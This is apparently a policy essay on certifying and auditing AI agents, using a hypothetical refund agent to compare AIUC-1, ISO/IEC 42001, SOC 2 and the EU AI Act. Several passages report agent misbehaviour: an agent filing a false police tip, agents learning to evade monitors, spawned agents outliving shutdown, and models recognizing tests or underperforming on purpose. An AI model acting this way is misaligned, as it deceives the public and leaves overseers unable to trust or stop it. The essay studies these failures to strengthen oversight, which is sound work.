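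In the meantime, the Cloud Security Alliance also works with schemes that check at intervals. On June 30, the alliance (2026) announced that it was adding AIUC-1 certification to its public registry. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* recommend that companies building on AI models have an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. For companies that use AI, its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* have the auditor ask whether the frequency of audits reflects how critical the AI service is. An agent that pays out money should therefore be audited more often than one that tells customers the opening hours, although the company proposes the schedule.

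### What counts as a material change

Under requirement E004 of AIUC-1, a company must define which changes to its AI system need approval and name a person to approve each kind. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed with the FSB in July 2026, reproduces the list of changes the company should include: the choice of model, material changes to the standing instructions, new or removed guardrails (software checks that block unwanted inputs or outputs), and changes to the users' workflow. The list also includes other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% rise or fall in evaluation results.

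The 10% threshold is useful because it can catch a change that looked harmless on paper, but it can miss a large rise in failures for an agent that is supposed to fail rarely. If the share of claims that the agent handles correctly falls from 99% to 90%, its failure rate increases tenfold, from 1% to 10%. The score falls by nine percentage points, or 9.1% of its earlier value, so the change is below the threshold on either reading.

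Small losses can also accumulate. If every weekly update lowers the score by 2% and the retailer compares each version only with the one before, it will never see a 10% fall. After 13 updates, the score will be about 77% of the original (0.98^13). The retailer can avoid this by comparing every new version with the last one that an outsider tested, though E004 doesn't specify that comparison.

The gap in E004 is larger for the refund tool, because the examples don't mention tools, permissions or memory. A careful company would treat a new payment tool as a change to the workflow, but a short-staffed one might argue that the workflow hasn't changed because customers still type their complaints into the same window.

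AIUC gives financial institutions much broader advice. It defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the approved operating envelope or an earlier assurance conclusion. Possible triggers include changes to tools, credentials, spending authority, memory, data sources, links with other agents and the number or type of customers. They also include events that nobody at the company decides on, such as an incident, a new threat or a decline in performance. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the institution can show which parts of the system the change does not affect. If the change takes the system outside its approved envelope, the institution should reconsider its decision to deploy before expanding use.

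This list is better than E004's, but it is advice to banks and other financial firms, and a company with an AIUC-1 certificate doesn't have to follow it. It also leaves a lot to judgment, since almost any update to an agent touches something on the list. The person who decides whether an update is "reasonably capable" of altering the risk usually works for the company that wants to release it.

The EU AI Act uses a narrower test. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented beforehand don't count. Without this exception, a system that learns every day might need daily reassessment. But the exception gives providers a reason to describe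 future changes broadly.

Nannini and colleagues count the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification among the main compliance problems for agents. Suppose the provider documented that the agent would learn from the case log. The provider presumably didn't plan for it to learn to pay late claims. It isn't clear whether one mistaken log entry, which nobody approved as an update, counts as a change to the system under the Act.

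If a company buys a high-risk agent and substantially modifies it, the Act treats the company as the new provider, responsible for the conformity assessment.

### Thirteen versions between two tests

An agent updated every week goes through about 13 versions between quarterly tests. The refund agent in the table also decides which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in installments, so the Act would treat it as high-risk. The remaining updates in the quarter are minor corrections.

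| Week | What happens | Review under AIUC-1's E004? | Reassessment under AIUC's advice to the FSB? | New assessment under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent gets a friendlier greeting | No | Probably not | No |
| 4 | The supplier replaces the model but keeps its name | Probably, if the retailer notices | Yes | Depends on what the provider planned for and whether compliance suffers |
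| 6 | The agent starts to read the case log | Not among the examples | Yes, as a new data source | Only if unplanned and compliance suffers |
| 8 | The refund cap rises from $100 to $300 | Arguably, as a weaker guardrail | Yes, as greater spending authority | Probably not |
| 10 | The agent may refuse installments without a clerk | Yes, as a change to the workflow | Yes, as less human oversight | Probably, because the Act requires human oversight |
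| 11 | No update, but the agent copies a mistaken late refund | No | Yes, once someone notices | Unclear |

Under both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Controls Matrix, the result would be the same in every row: the retailer reassesses if it considers the change significant. The ISO auditor may see the approval records months later.

Most of these reviews are internal. Under AIUC-1, a change that needs approval also needs testing before deployment, but the company does this testing itself. The outside tester arrives in week 13 and examines the version in use at that time. If the retailer raised the refund cap in week 8 and lowered it again in week 12, the tester would never examine the agent with the higher cap.

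The EU route through a notified body is stricter. The provider has to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. But this route wouldn't apply to the installment agent, because providers assess credit systems themselves.

A scheme could also cancel the certificate whenever anything changes, as Tuan and Sanyal propose. The retailer would then lose its certificate almost every week unless it could repeat the tests automatically. That might be worth doing, since the certificate would always apply to the version in use. But the certificate would remain valid in week 11, when the agent began to overpay even though its code, model and rules had not changed since the week before.

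### Monitoring, and who sees the results

Because no update caused the overpayments, the retailer would have to find them by watching the agent at work. Under AIUC-1, companies should log every tool call, look for attempts to gain unauthorized access or exceed the agent's scope, and set alerts for actions that cross security boundaries. These measures would probably catch an agent that tried to open the payroll system, but a late $90 refund through the approved payment tool might not set off any alert.

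Requirement C008 fits the overpayments better. It covers continuing checks across the company's list of risks, including regular evaluations, output samples and tracking of behavior patterns. Requirement C009 covers ways for users to report problems and pause, stop or redirect the system. AIUC's filing lists both as optional, along with C007, an alert that sends high-risk outputs to a person. An earlier copy of the standard, in myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, also lists C007 as optional and gives a review every 12 months. AIUC's online registry determines which requirements are mandatory, so a buyer should check the current entries and ask the vendor which optional ones it selected. An AIUC-1 certificate alone is weak evidence that anyone regularly samples the agent's work.

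The AI Act requires more for high-risk systems. The provider has to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Where relevant, the provider must also analyze how the system interacts with other AI systems, which few certification criteria mention. A company that uses the system has to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about risks. These duties don't apply yet, and they don't cover the ordinary refund agent.

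In all these schemes, the company that runs or sells the agent sees most of the data. An ISO auditor sees a sample once a year. AIUC sees the results of its own tests, and the auditor sees the logs that the company produces as evidence. Customers usually see only the certificate. Companies have decent reasons to limit access, because logs of an agent's work contain names, addresses and business secrets. But this also means that the people who can best observe the agent's behavior often have the most to lose from reporting it.

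Without exposing anyone's data, a company could publish figures such as the number of refunds it checked, the number outside its policy and the average time before someone noticed those. None of the three schemes in the first table requires a retailer to publish such figures for its refund agent.

Monitoring can also lose its value if its scores influence the agent's training. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may then learn to evade the monitor, and recommend keeping the scores out of the training signal. To improve next week's agent, the retailer can safely use its weekly findings to correct the case log or tighten the software that checks purchase dates. If it instead rewards the model for avoiding the monitor's flags, it may get fewer flags without getting fewer bad refunds.

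### Incident reports

The AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so wrongful refunds will rarely qualify.

AIUC proposes to the FSB a much wider definition of an incident, which includes financial losses and unauthorized actions. It also wants firms to share information about near misses. For each event, firms would record the cause, how they discovered it, how long discovery took and which control limited the damage. A certifier could use these records to learn which failures similar agents have already had in deployment and add them to its tests.

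Near misses can be informative. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one involving Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police through an online form, saying it had seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. A company that reported only actual harm could omit this incident, and other companies would not learn from it that a routine browsing task can end in a false police tip.

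AIUC-1 requires plans for three kinds of failure: security breaches, harmful outputs that significantly hurt customers, and invented facts that cost customers a lot of money. An agent that overpays its customers doesn't fit any of these well. The suggested recipients of breach notices include customers, regulators and vendors, but not the certifier. AIUC may learn of an incident through an insurance claim, but only if the company has insurance with AIUC and chooses to file a claim.

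### Suspension and withdrawal

ISO/IEC's general rules for certifiers of management systems let a certifier suspend a certificate when a company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, refuses the scheduled audits or asks for a suspension. A certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. Under TÜV NORD's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*, the reviewer who decides whether to suspend must not have carried out the audits, and may contact both the auditor and the client.

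These rules concern the management system, so the retailer would not normally lose its ISO certificate over one bad refund, or even a few hundred. It would first get time to find and correct the cause. It would be at serious risk of losing the certificate if it knew about the overpayments and did nothing for months.

In other industries, it is much easier to suspend a certificate for administrative reasons than for misconduct. PJR, which certifies electronics recyclers, suspends a client one day after the due date if the scheme's license fee is unpaid, and withdraws the certificate if the fee is still unpaid 45 days later. But a recycler that breaks legal requirements, such as those on permits, gets the standard time for corrective action before suspension. An AI agent's misconduct is harder to establish than an unpaid fee because it usually requires an investigation and leaves room for argument.

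No certifier appears to have announced that it suspended an AI certificate because of how a system behaved in use, but such a suspension might not appear in public records. ANAB, the American accreditation body, publishes a list of suspensions, but it covers certifiers, not the companies they certify. It includes seven suspensions from October 2022 to October 2025, six voluntary and one for financial reasons.

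The schemes are also young. Zeltser observes that a new certification takes several cycles to settle, as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask, and that AIUC-1 is just starting this process. The lack of known suspensions is therefore weak evidence that certified agents behave well. Buyers would learn more if the schemes published every suspension and the reason for it, including suspensions later lifted.

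Suspending a private certificate doesn't stop the agent, either. The retailer would have to take down the badge but could let the agent keep paying refunds. Under the AI Act, the authorities can order a provider to correct a dangerous system or take it off the market. Even a company that wants to stop its agents may find it harder than expected, because Reid and colleagues warn that if one agent has started others, those can keep running after the first shuts down unless the stop signal reaches them too.

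### What continuous checking costs

Once an engineer has written the software to compare refunds with purchase dates, it can check all 5,000 refunds every week with almost no further work. Checks that need human judgment take far more work. If a clerk needs two minutes to decide whether a refund was justified, reviewing all 5,000 takes about 167 hours a week, the work of four full-time employees. Reviewing 300 takes ten hours.

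Reviewers also get worse at catching mistakes when they have too much to review. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to trust the automated result or approve requests by reflex, and note that this can go unnoticed long before anything fails. They suggest limiting each reviewer's load and adding known mistakes to the queue. If the retailer plants 20 bad refunds and the clerk catches 12, the weekly count of bad refunds is probably far too low. An auditor could ask for this catch rate, which is better evidence of human oversight than the clerk's name in a procedure.

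Repeating the outside tests each week would also be expensive. Suppose a full test has 5,000 scenarios and each costs $1 to run and grade. A quarterly test costs $5,000, while 13 weekly tests cost $65,000. If the tester runs only the 500 scenarios that each update is most likely to affect, the weekly tests cost $6,500 for the quarter. This supports AIUC's preference for targeted reassessment, but the tester can still misjudge which scenarios an update will affect.

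Tests with several agents are the hardest to repeat. Reid and colleagues say they can become prohibitively expensive, because the number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. For a retailer whose agents deal with several carriers' agents, monitoring the live system may be the only affordable way to check how they interact.

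### What monitoring catches, and what it catches too late

Monitoring has an advantage over testing when failures take time to develop. Reid and colleagues note that failures between agents often need time to emerge, spread and grow. A month of live refunds gives them that time, and nobody has to guess beforehand which entry in the case log will mislead the agent. Monitoring covers far more cases than most tests, so it can reveal failures that happen once in 50,000 claims. It also largely avoids evaluation awareness, because the customers are real.

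However, the agent has already acted by the time anyone reads the log. According to draft minutes from NAIC (2026), the association of American insurance regulators, one speaker at an August meeting warned that an agent's error can trigger others and move through a workflow before a person can intervene. AIUC suggests that financial institutions measure how much money an agent can move, how fast, and how long they take to detect, contain and reverse a mistake. Multiplying the amount an agent can move per minute by the minutes needed to detect and contain a mistake gives a rough limit on the loss. If the retailer's agent can pay one $100 refund a minute and the retailer needs four hours to notice and stop it, the retailer can lose at most $24,000. A cap of 20 refunds an hour reduces this to $8,000.

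This arithmetic works for refunds because each payment has a known limit. It doesn't work for an agent that can publish software, since the damage depends on who installs it, as with Mythos 5's malicious package. Actions like this have to be checked before they take effect. A company can hold every public release until a person approves it, or delay unusual payments for a day while the software examines them. These checks slow the agent down, and its owner will notice the delays every day.

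Some harms may not show up in the monitoring data. If the agent refuses valid claims, the retailer has no suspicious payment to investigate, and its refund costs go down. Some customers will complain, but others will give up and shop elsewhere. To find these errors, the retailer has to sample refused claims as well as paid ones, even though correcting the mistakes will cost it money.

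## Does certification test documents or behavior?

Few certification criteria would require the retailer to check whether its agent had refused valid claims. Critics of certification would call this typical. In their view, the company writes procedures, an auditor reads them, and nobody outside the company learns how the agent treats its customers.

The strongest criticism is that a certificate can leave buyers worse off than no certificate. The company chooses the scope, hires the auditor and supplies the records that the auditor samples. Even if everyone is honest, the auditor can write a favorable report without seeing the agent handle a single claim. A buyer who would otherwise have tried the agent for a week then trusts the certificate and skips the trial. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility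 to an inadequate system.

The criticism that certification tests documents rather than behavior combines three claims: companies can meet the criteria with documents alone, auditors depend on the companies they audit, and auditors don't get enough access to test what matters. Each would need a different remedy. Better access doesn't remove an auditor's fear of losing the client, and even an auditor without that fear may have to use criteria that don't test behavior.

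### How a lab or an employer can pass on paper

One well-documented case is the probabilistic genotyping software that many American crime laboratories use. It compares a suspect's DNA with DNA from a crime scene, even when the sample mixes DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he didn't.

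A lab has to test the software on its own samples before using it in criminal cases, and ASB 018, an American standard from 2020, sets requirements for these tests. The tests are mainly meant to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits the labs had established.

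Jin and colleagues compared five test reports from four labs, more than 280 pages in all, with the standard's requirements and concluded that all five could count as compliant. But none of the labs used the software's errors to restrict which types of DNA sample the software may analyze, which was the purpose of the testing.

The tests had other weaknesses. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can spoil the result. In a report from New York City's lab, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other labs gave the software the true number, which an analyst doesn't have in a real case. Maryland's lab found that the software missed true contributors up to 16% of the time. The lab concluded that the software had performed as expected, but it hadn't said what level of performance it expected. The same lab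 used only one four-person sample to test how much results varied between runs.

The standard's wording permits all this. Labs must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors, and a lab can do either without much testing.

Jin and colleagues' study is good evidence of what the standard allows, but it can't show that the standard made anyone's tests worse. They read the standard as permissively as they could. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only the Maryland report claims to comply with it. Two of the researchers also testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software.

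It also complicates the charge, because these labs not only wrote procedures but also ran the software many times and reported its errors. But they had no clear pass mark, and some never tested the software and the analyst together. AIUC-1's outside tests have no pass mark either. If the refund agent paid three of 60 late claims, a lenient tester could write that it refused most of them, as expected.

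New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. According to Jin and colleagues, researchers who studied the law found that an audit might comply with it and still assess bias incompletely. Employers can also avoid the audit, because they have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers their tool.

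One of the groups they cite, Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their software only helps a person who makes the decision. An outsider can't tell why an employer hasn't published an audit, so the law is hard to enforce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully. The retailer could similarly avoid scrutiny by leaving its refund agent out of a certificate's scope.

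Research on how to audit a whole system is also thin. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together and how the system interacts with users and other systems. Many of an agent's failures start in these interactions. The refund agent, for example, went wrong because of what its case log contained, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

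Of 4,259 documents, 58 met the review's criteria. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method without applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The documents described more than 28 approaches and 33 different qualities to assess. Some researchers didn't measure what they claimed to. In one document, researchers said they were auditing systems that classify skin cancer, but reported only how well the models classified images.

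Davis and colleagues searched the databases in November 2024 and left out the ISO standards themselves, so their figures are weak evidence about the certificates companies buy today. The figures do suggest that AIUC had little published research to draw on when it wrote its scheme.

### The implants that nobody tested

A breast implant scandal shows how badly certification can fail when the certifier looks mainly at a manufacturer's quality system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

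The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for these implants. It had approved PIP's quality system and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. During that time it never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of an implant.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that, under the law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to do whatever was necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court left damages largely to national law.

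A chemical test of one implant might well have exposed the fraud, but Schmitt also argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered it from other documents. He pointed to delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Invoices are much harder to arrange for an inspection than the quality manual a company prepares for its auditor, because a supplier writes them to get paid.

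The same distinction applies to the refund agent. An auditor who compared a list of payments from the retailer's bank with the purchase dates would have found the late refunds that were missing from the weekly report to management. The auditor would still have been reading documents, but would have learned a lot about the agent's behavior.

The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and a notified body now has to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. The AI Act doesn't require surprise visits, though a surprise check of an agent could take little effort. The auditor could choose a date at random and ask for that day's refunds within the hour, before anyone had time to select the good ones.

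### Who pays the auditor

PIP chose and paid its own auditor, TÜV Rheinland, as companies seeking certification nearly always do. An auditor who finds too many problems risks losing the next contract to one who finds fewer.

Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes this pressure in the market for SOC 2 reports. Dozens of software vendors sell tools that collect evidence for the reports. Some promise results within weeks or even hours and send their clients to accounting firms in their own networks. The accountants in the article like the tools, which can pull records directly from a client's systems, but worry that vendors promise a price and a deadline that leave no time for a proper examination. A rushed accountant may just ask the client whether a control works and accept the answer. Terry O'Brien of Schellman says some firms' reports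 are identical except for the client's logo.

The critics in the article work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, and they give no figure for how many reports are inadequate. Still, the AICPA took the problem seriously enough to send an alert in May 2026 to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). A firm's SOC 2 examinations don't meet professional standards if their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt them to each client.

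A reviewer usually can't find this problem in a single file, because each file can look good on its own. Reviewers who see warning signs may therefore compare about five files from different partners. Someone could check AI certificates the same way. If an auditor sampled 25 records at a retailer whose agent pays refunds and another 25 at a publisher whose agent recommends books, the auditor probably gave little thought to what either agent could do wrong.

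Contracts can also weaken an auditor's independence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that agreements with tool vendors can limit an accountant's ability to set the scope and timing of an engagement, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. An AI auditor who may examine only the records shown on a vendor's dashboard has the same problem, even if the vendor never asks for a favorable result.

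Some auditors want stricter rules for themselves. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before an audit begins, and independent review of audit quality. She also wants reports to state what the auditor left out, because customers may read a narrow finding as approval of the whole system. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, makes a similar appeal, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors would gain from rules that make cheap audits harder to sell, but here their interests largely match those of buyers.

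The problem may be worse for small organizations that specialize in testing AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Losing one client would threaten a group of ten testers with two clients far more than it would a large accounting firm.

There is good evidence from outside AI that how auditors are paid matters. In an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that the same kind of auditor can report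 much more truthfully under a different arrangement, but it changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays.

### What an auditor can learn with more access

An independent auditor's evidence still depends on what the company lets the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most capable models. Each level specifies how much access the auditor gets and what the auditor could still miss.

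| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through the interface that customers' software uses, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documentation | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
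| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Part of the systems' inner workings, samples of logs, records of past incidents, and interviews with staff | Sloppy safety work and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to the models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
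| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, checks of the hardware, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable, expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year, and judged the third and fourth not yet feasible. They recommend the first as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The paper has dozens of authors, including two from AIUC, and some of their employers would benefit from more demand for audits. But Brundage and colleagues are unusually frank about what each kind of audit can't find.

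At the first level, the auditor mostly has to accept the company's statements. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week test found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one in use. The auditor also uses some access to the model's internals to investigate whether it underperforms on purpose. The second level is therefore the lowest level that seriously addresses evaluation awareness, though no method can yet reliably rule it out.

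A first-level audit of an OpenAI product in June 2026 would probably have missed the agents' message board, because those agents were running in internal tests. A second-level auditor would have interviewed staff and might have heard about the early warning, but only if the auditor asked the right team and someone on it thought it worth mentioning.

These levels are far too expensive for the retailer. At $4,500 a week, the refund agent's losses would take 67 weeks to reach the $300,000 that the cheapest audit might cost. The retailer's auditor also has an easier job, because the orders, refunds, tool settings and case log are on the retailer's systems. The exception is the model, which belongs to a supplier that may refuse to let a customer's auditor examine it. The claim that auditors lack access is therefore strongest for companies that build models. Auditors of ordinary agents can often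 get most of what they need, but many schemes don't require them to use it.

Limited access remains an obstacle for systems that combine several companies' products. Davis and colleagues found that only about a quarter of their documents explicitly involved outside vendors, and nearly three-quarters used an internal approach to auditing. They point to medical devices, where one international program gives participating authorities full access to the systems they audit. Trade secrets haven't prevented this. The EU's Code of Practice calls for appropriate access for outside evaluators of the most capable models but doesn't explain what that means in practice. More access would help companies too, since an evaluator who sees very little can also overestimate a danger.

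### In defense of documents

Defenders of document-based audits can reply that some important controls don't show up when an agent is tested. Testing the refund agent can show whether it pays a late claim on Tuesday, but not who may raise its spending limit, whether anyone reads the weekly report, or what happened to the last employee who reported a problem. An auditor can look for those answers in approval records, repair tickets and interviews.

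The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how much such controls matter. According to analyses that Davis and colleagues cite, Boeing had updated the flight-control software without adequate review, and the pilots weren't adequately trained to respond to its errors. An auditor who compared the record of software changes with the training plan could have noticed both problems without flying the plane. But the crashes happened even though aviation has some of the strictest certification in any industry, which shows that good rules don't guarantee that anyone will check for the right problems.

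Documents also cover more time than most tests. A six-month refund log might include a holiday rush, a change of carrier and a week when half the clerks were ill, all of which a tester visiting for two days in March would miss.

Another reply is that process audits scale. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and a full test of each costs $5,000. Testing all of them every quarter would cost $20 million a year. An audit of how the company approves and monitors agents covers all 1,000, along with those it will build next month, at a small fraction of that cost. This argument is strong when teams create agents every day, as they do at Stripe, but weaker when a few agents can do most of the damage. If 20 of them can move money, testing just those would cost $400,000 a year, and the company could rely on the process audit for the rest.

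### Cars that recognized the test

Defenders of document-based certification can also point out that a product may detect a behavioral test and behave differently during it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. When it detected a test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

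The cars had passed a physical test, so the failure can't be blamed on auditors who only read documents. The test had precise instruments and a clear pass mark, which is most of what the DNA labs' tests lacked, but it failed because the cars could detect when they were being tested.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU, which was already developing an on-road test, began to require one for new car models in September 2017. At first the test allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. That was lenient, but a car that emitted 20 times the limit could no longer pass.

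For agents, the closest equivalent of the on-road test is checking their real work using records from software they can't alter. The retailer's comparison of refunds with purchase dates is one example.

Agents are harder to audit than cars in one respect. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognize emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and for people who knew about it. A model can learn to recognize tests without its developers intending or knowing it, so an auditor could get honest answers from the whole team and still not find out.

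Documents were useful in the Volkswagen case too. American law required the company to describe such software when it applied for approval to sell the cars, and Volkswagen hadn't done so. The false application helped the EPA hold the company responsible, though it hadn't helped anyone detect the pollution. A signed statement that the refund agent can't pay late claims would help a customer or an insurer in a similar way, even if nobody had tested whether it was true.

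Neither kind of evidence is sufficient alone. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment has to cover both the process and its outcomes, and calls for evidence that the assessment method itself works. The obvious test for certification is to compare how often certified agents and similar uncertified ones fail, but no scheme appears to have published such a comparison.

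### How the charge applies to each scheme

The three claims affect the schemes quite differently.

| Scheme | Can a company pass on paper? | Who pays, and who checks the assessor? | Does the assessor test the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Largely, although auditors also interview staff and watch them work | The company pays, and an accreditation body can check the certifier | Not required |
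| SOC 2 | Largely, although a Type 2 report covers months of records | The company pays, and other accountants review the firm's work | Not required |
| AI Controls Matrix | Depends on how the auditor reads verbs such as "verify" | Depends on who carries out the audit | Allowed, but probably not required |
| Fraunhofer catalog | Yes for autonomy, but reliability requires tests | The catalog can be used by different assessors under different arrangements | Optional, since the assessor may rely on the developer's results |
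| AIUC-1 | Not where a requirement calls for outside tests | The company pays, and AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificate | Yes, every three months |
| EU AI Act, with a notified body | Largely, if the provider's test reports look adequate | The provider pays, and a member state designates and monitors the notified body | Only if the provider's tests fall short |

The complaint that certification tests documents rather than behavior is correct for ISO/IEC 42001, if one expects the certificate to describe how an agent behaves. But the certificate contains no such claim, so much of the fault lies with companies that advertise it as proof of a safe product and with buyers who believe them. A fairer complaint is that the result depends so much on how curious the auditor is.

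The bigger worry with SOC 2 is the pressure to produce reports cheaply and quickly. An accountant with a fixed fee and a two-week deadline has little reason to look closely at an agent's permissions. Peer review should catch the worst cases, though usually after customers have relied on the reports.

The criticism that certification tests only documents applies least to AIUC-1, because its testers attack the agent. Critics have a stronger case against AIUC's incentives, which matter more because the tests have no passing score.

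The criticism that certification tests documents rather than behavior is fair for the Fraunhofer catalog's chapter on autonomy, which covers the refund agent's most expensive mistake, but not for its chapter on reliability. The AI Controls Matrix is more promising for this case because its instructions are for auditors to examine the agent's logs.

A notified body is in a stronger position under the AI Act than TÜV Rheinland was with PIP. But it has to test only if it is dissatisfied, and PIP's inspectors were satisfied for ten years. Nobody yet knows how readily notified bodies will use their new powers. If a provider assesses its own system, no outside body checks it, and all three claims apply with more force.

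### Proposed remedies

Some governments want to start with the testers. Singapore, for example, plans to accredit firms that test AI applications. Accreditation could help with disagreements like the one between the institutes in Singapore and Korea, which gave the same models very different scores. An accreditor could give every applicant the same agent with hidden faults and see which faults each one finds. Outside bodies already test medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending each one the same sample.

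Such a check would show more about a tester's skill than a certificate or four years of work in information technology. But it wouldn't change who pays the tester or prevent a company from hiring an excellent tester to examine its most harmless agent.

Britain has concentrated on building an AI assurance profession. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the technology ministry (DSIT) published in September 2025, lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the market's main challenges. The government's plans included a code of ethics, a skills framework, guidance on the information assessors need, and an £11 million fund for new methods. These plans address the lack of access to information more directly than accreditation does, but guidance can't make a reluctant company open its records.

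A profession also takes time to develop. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current work on AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), Bramwell objects that the Illinois law requires an audit from "a profession that does not exist". This is an exaggeration, because accountants, security testers and AI researchers can each do part of the job, but few people can do all of it. The auditors companies hire under the White House accord will therefore have to assemble teams from several professions, and someone on each team will need the authority to say that the combined evidence isn't good enough.

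Other proposals concern how assessments are funded. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that AI safety claims depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they choose. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test some models. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would handle accreditation, funding and independence together. If the clearinghouse also assigned assessors to companies, it would resemble the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. But a single organization would decide which testers get work, so a mistake in its methods could spread to every assessment it funds.

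Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, modeled on the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. They also recommend standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. At their third assurance level, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. A simple version of this would suit ordinary agents too. An insurer could choose the tester, pay for the test and add the cost to the retailer's premium, as long as the insurer doesn't also sell the certificate.

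The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Accreditation could make it more likely that companies are protected at the public's expense. For example, a retailer whose agent refused hundreds of valid claims could show a court a clean report from an accredited tester who had checked only for overpayments. Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring each report to list what the tester didn't examine, and by refusing to treat a certificate as a defense against legal claims about anything on that list.
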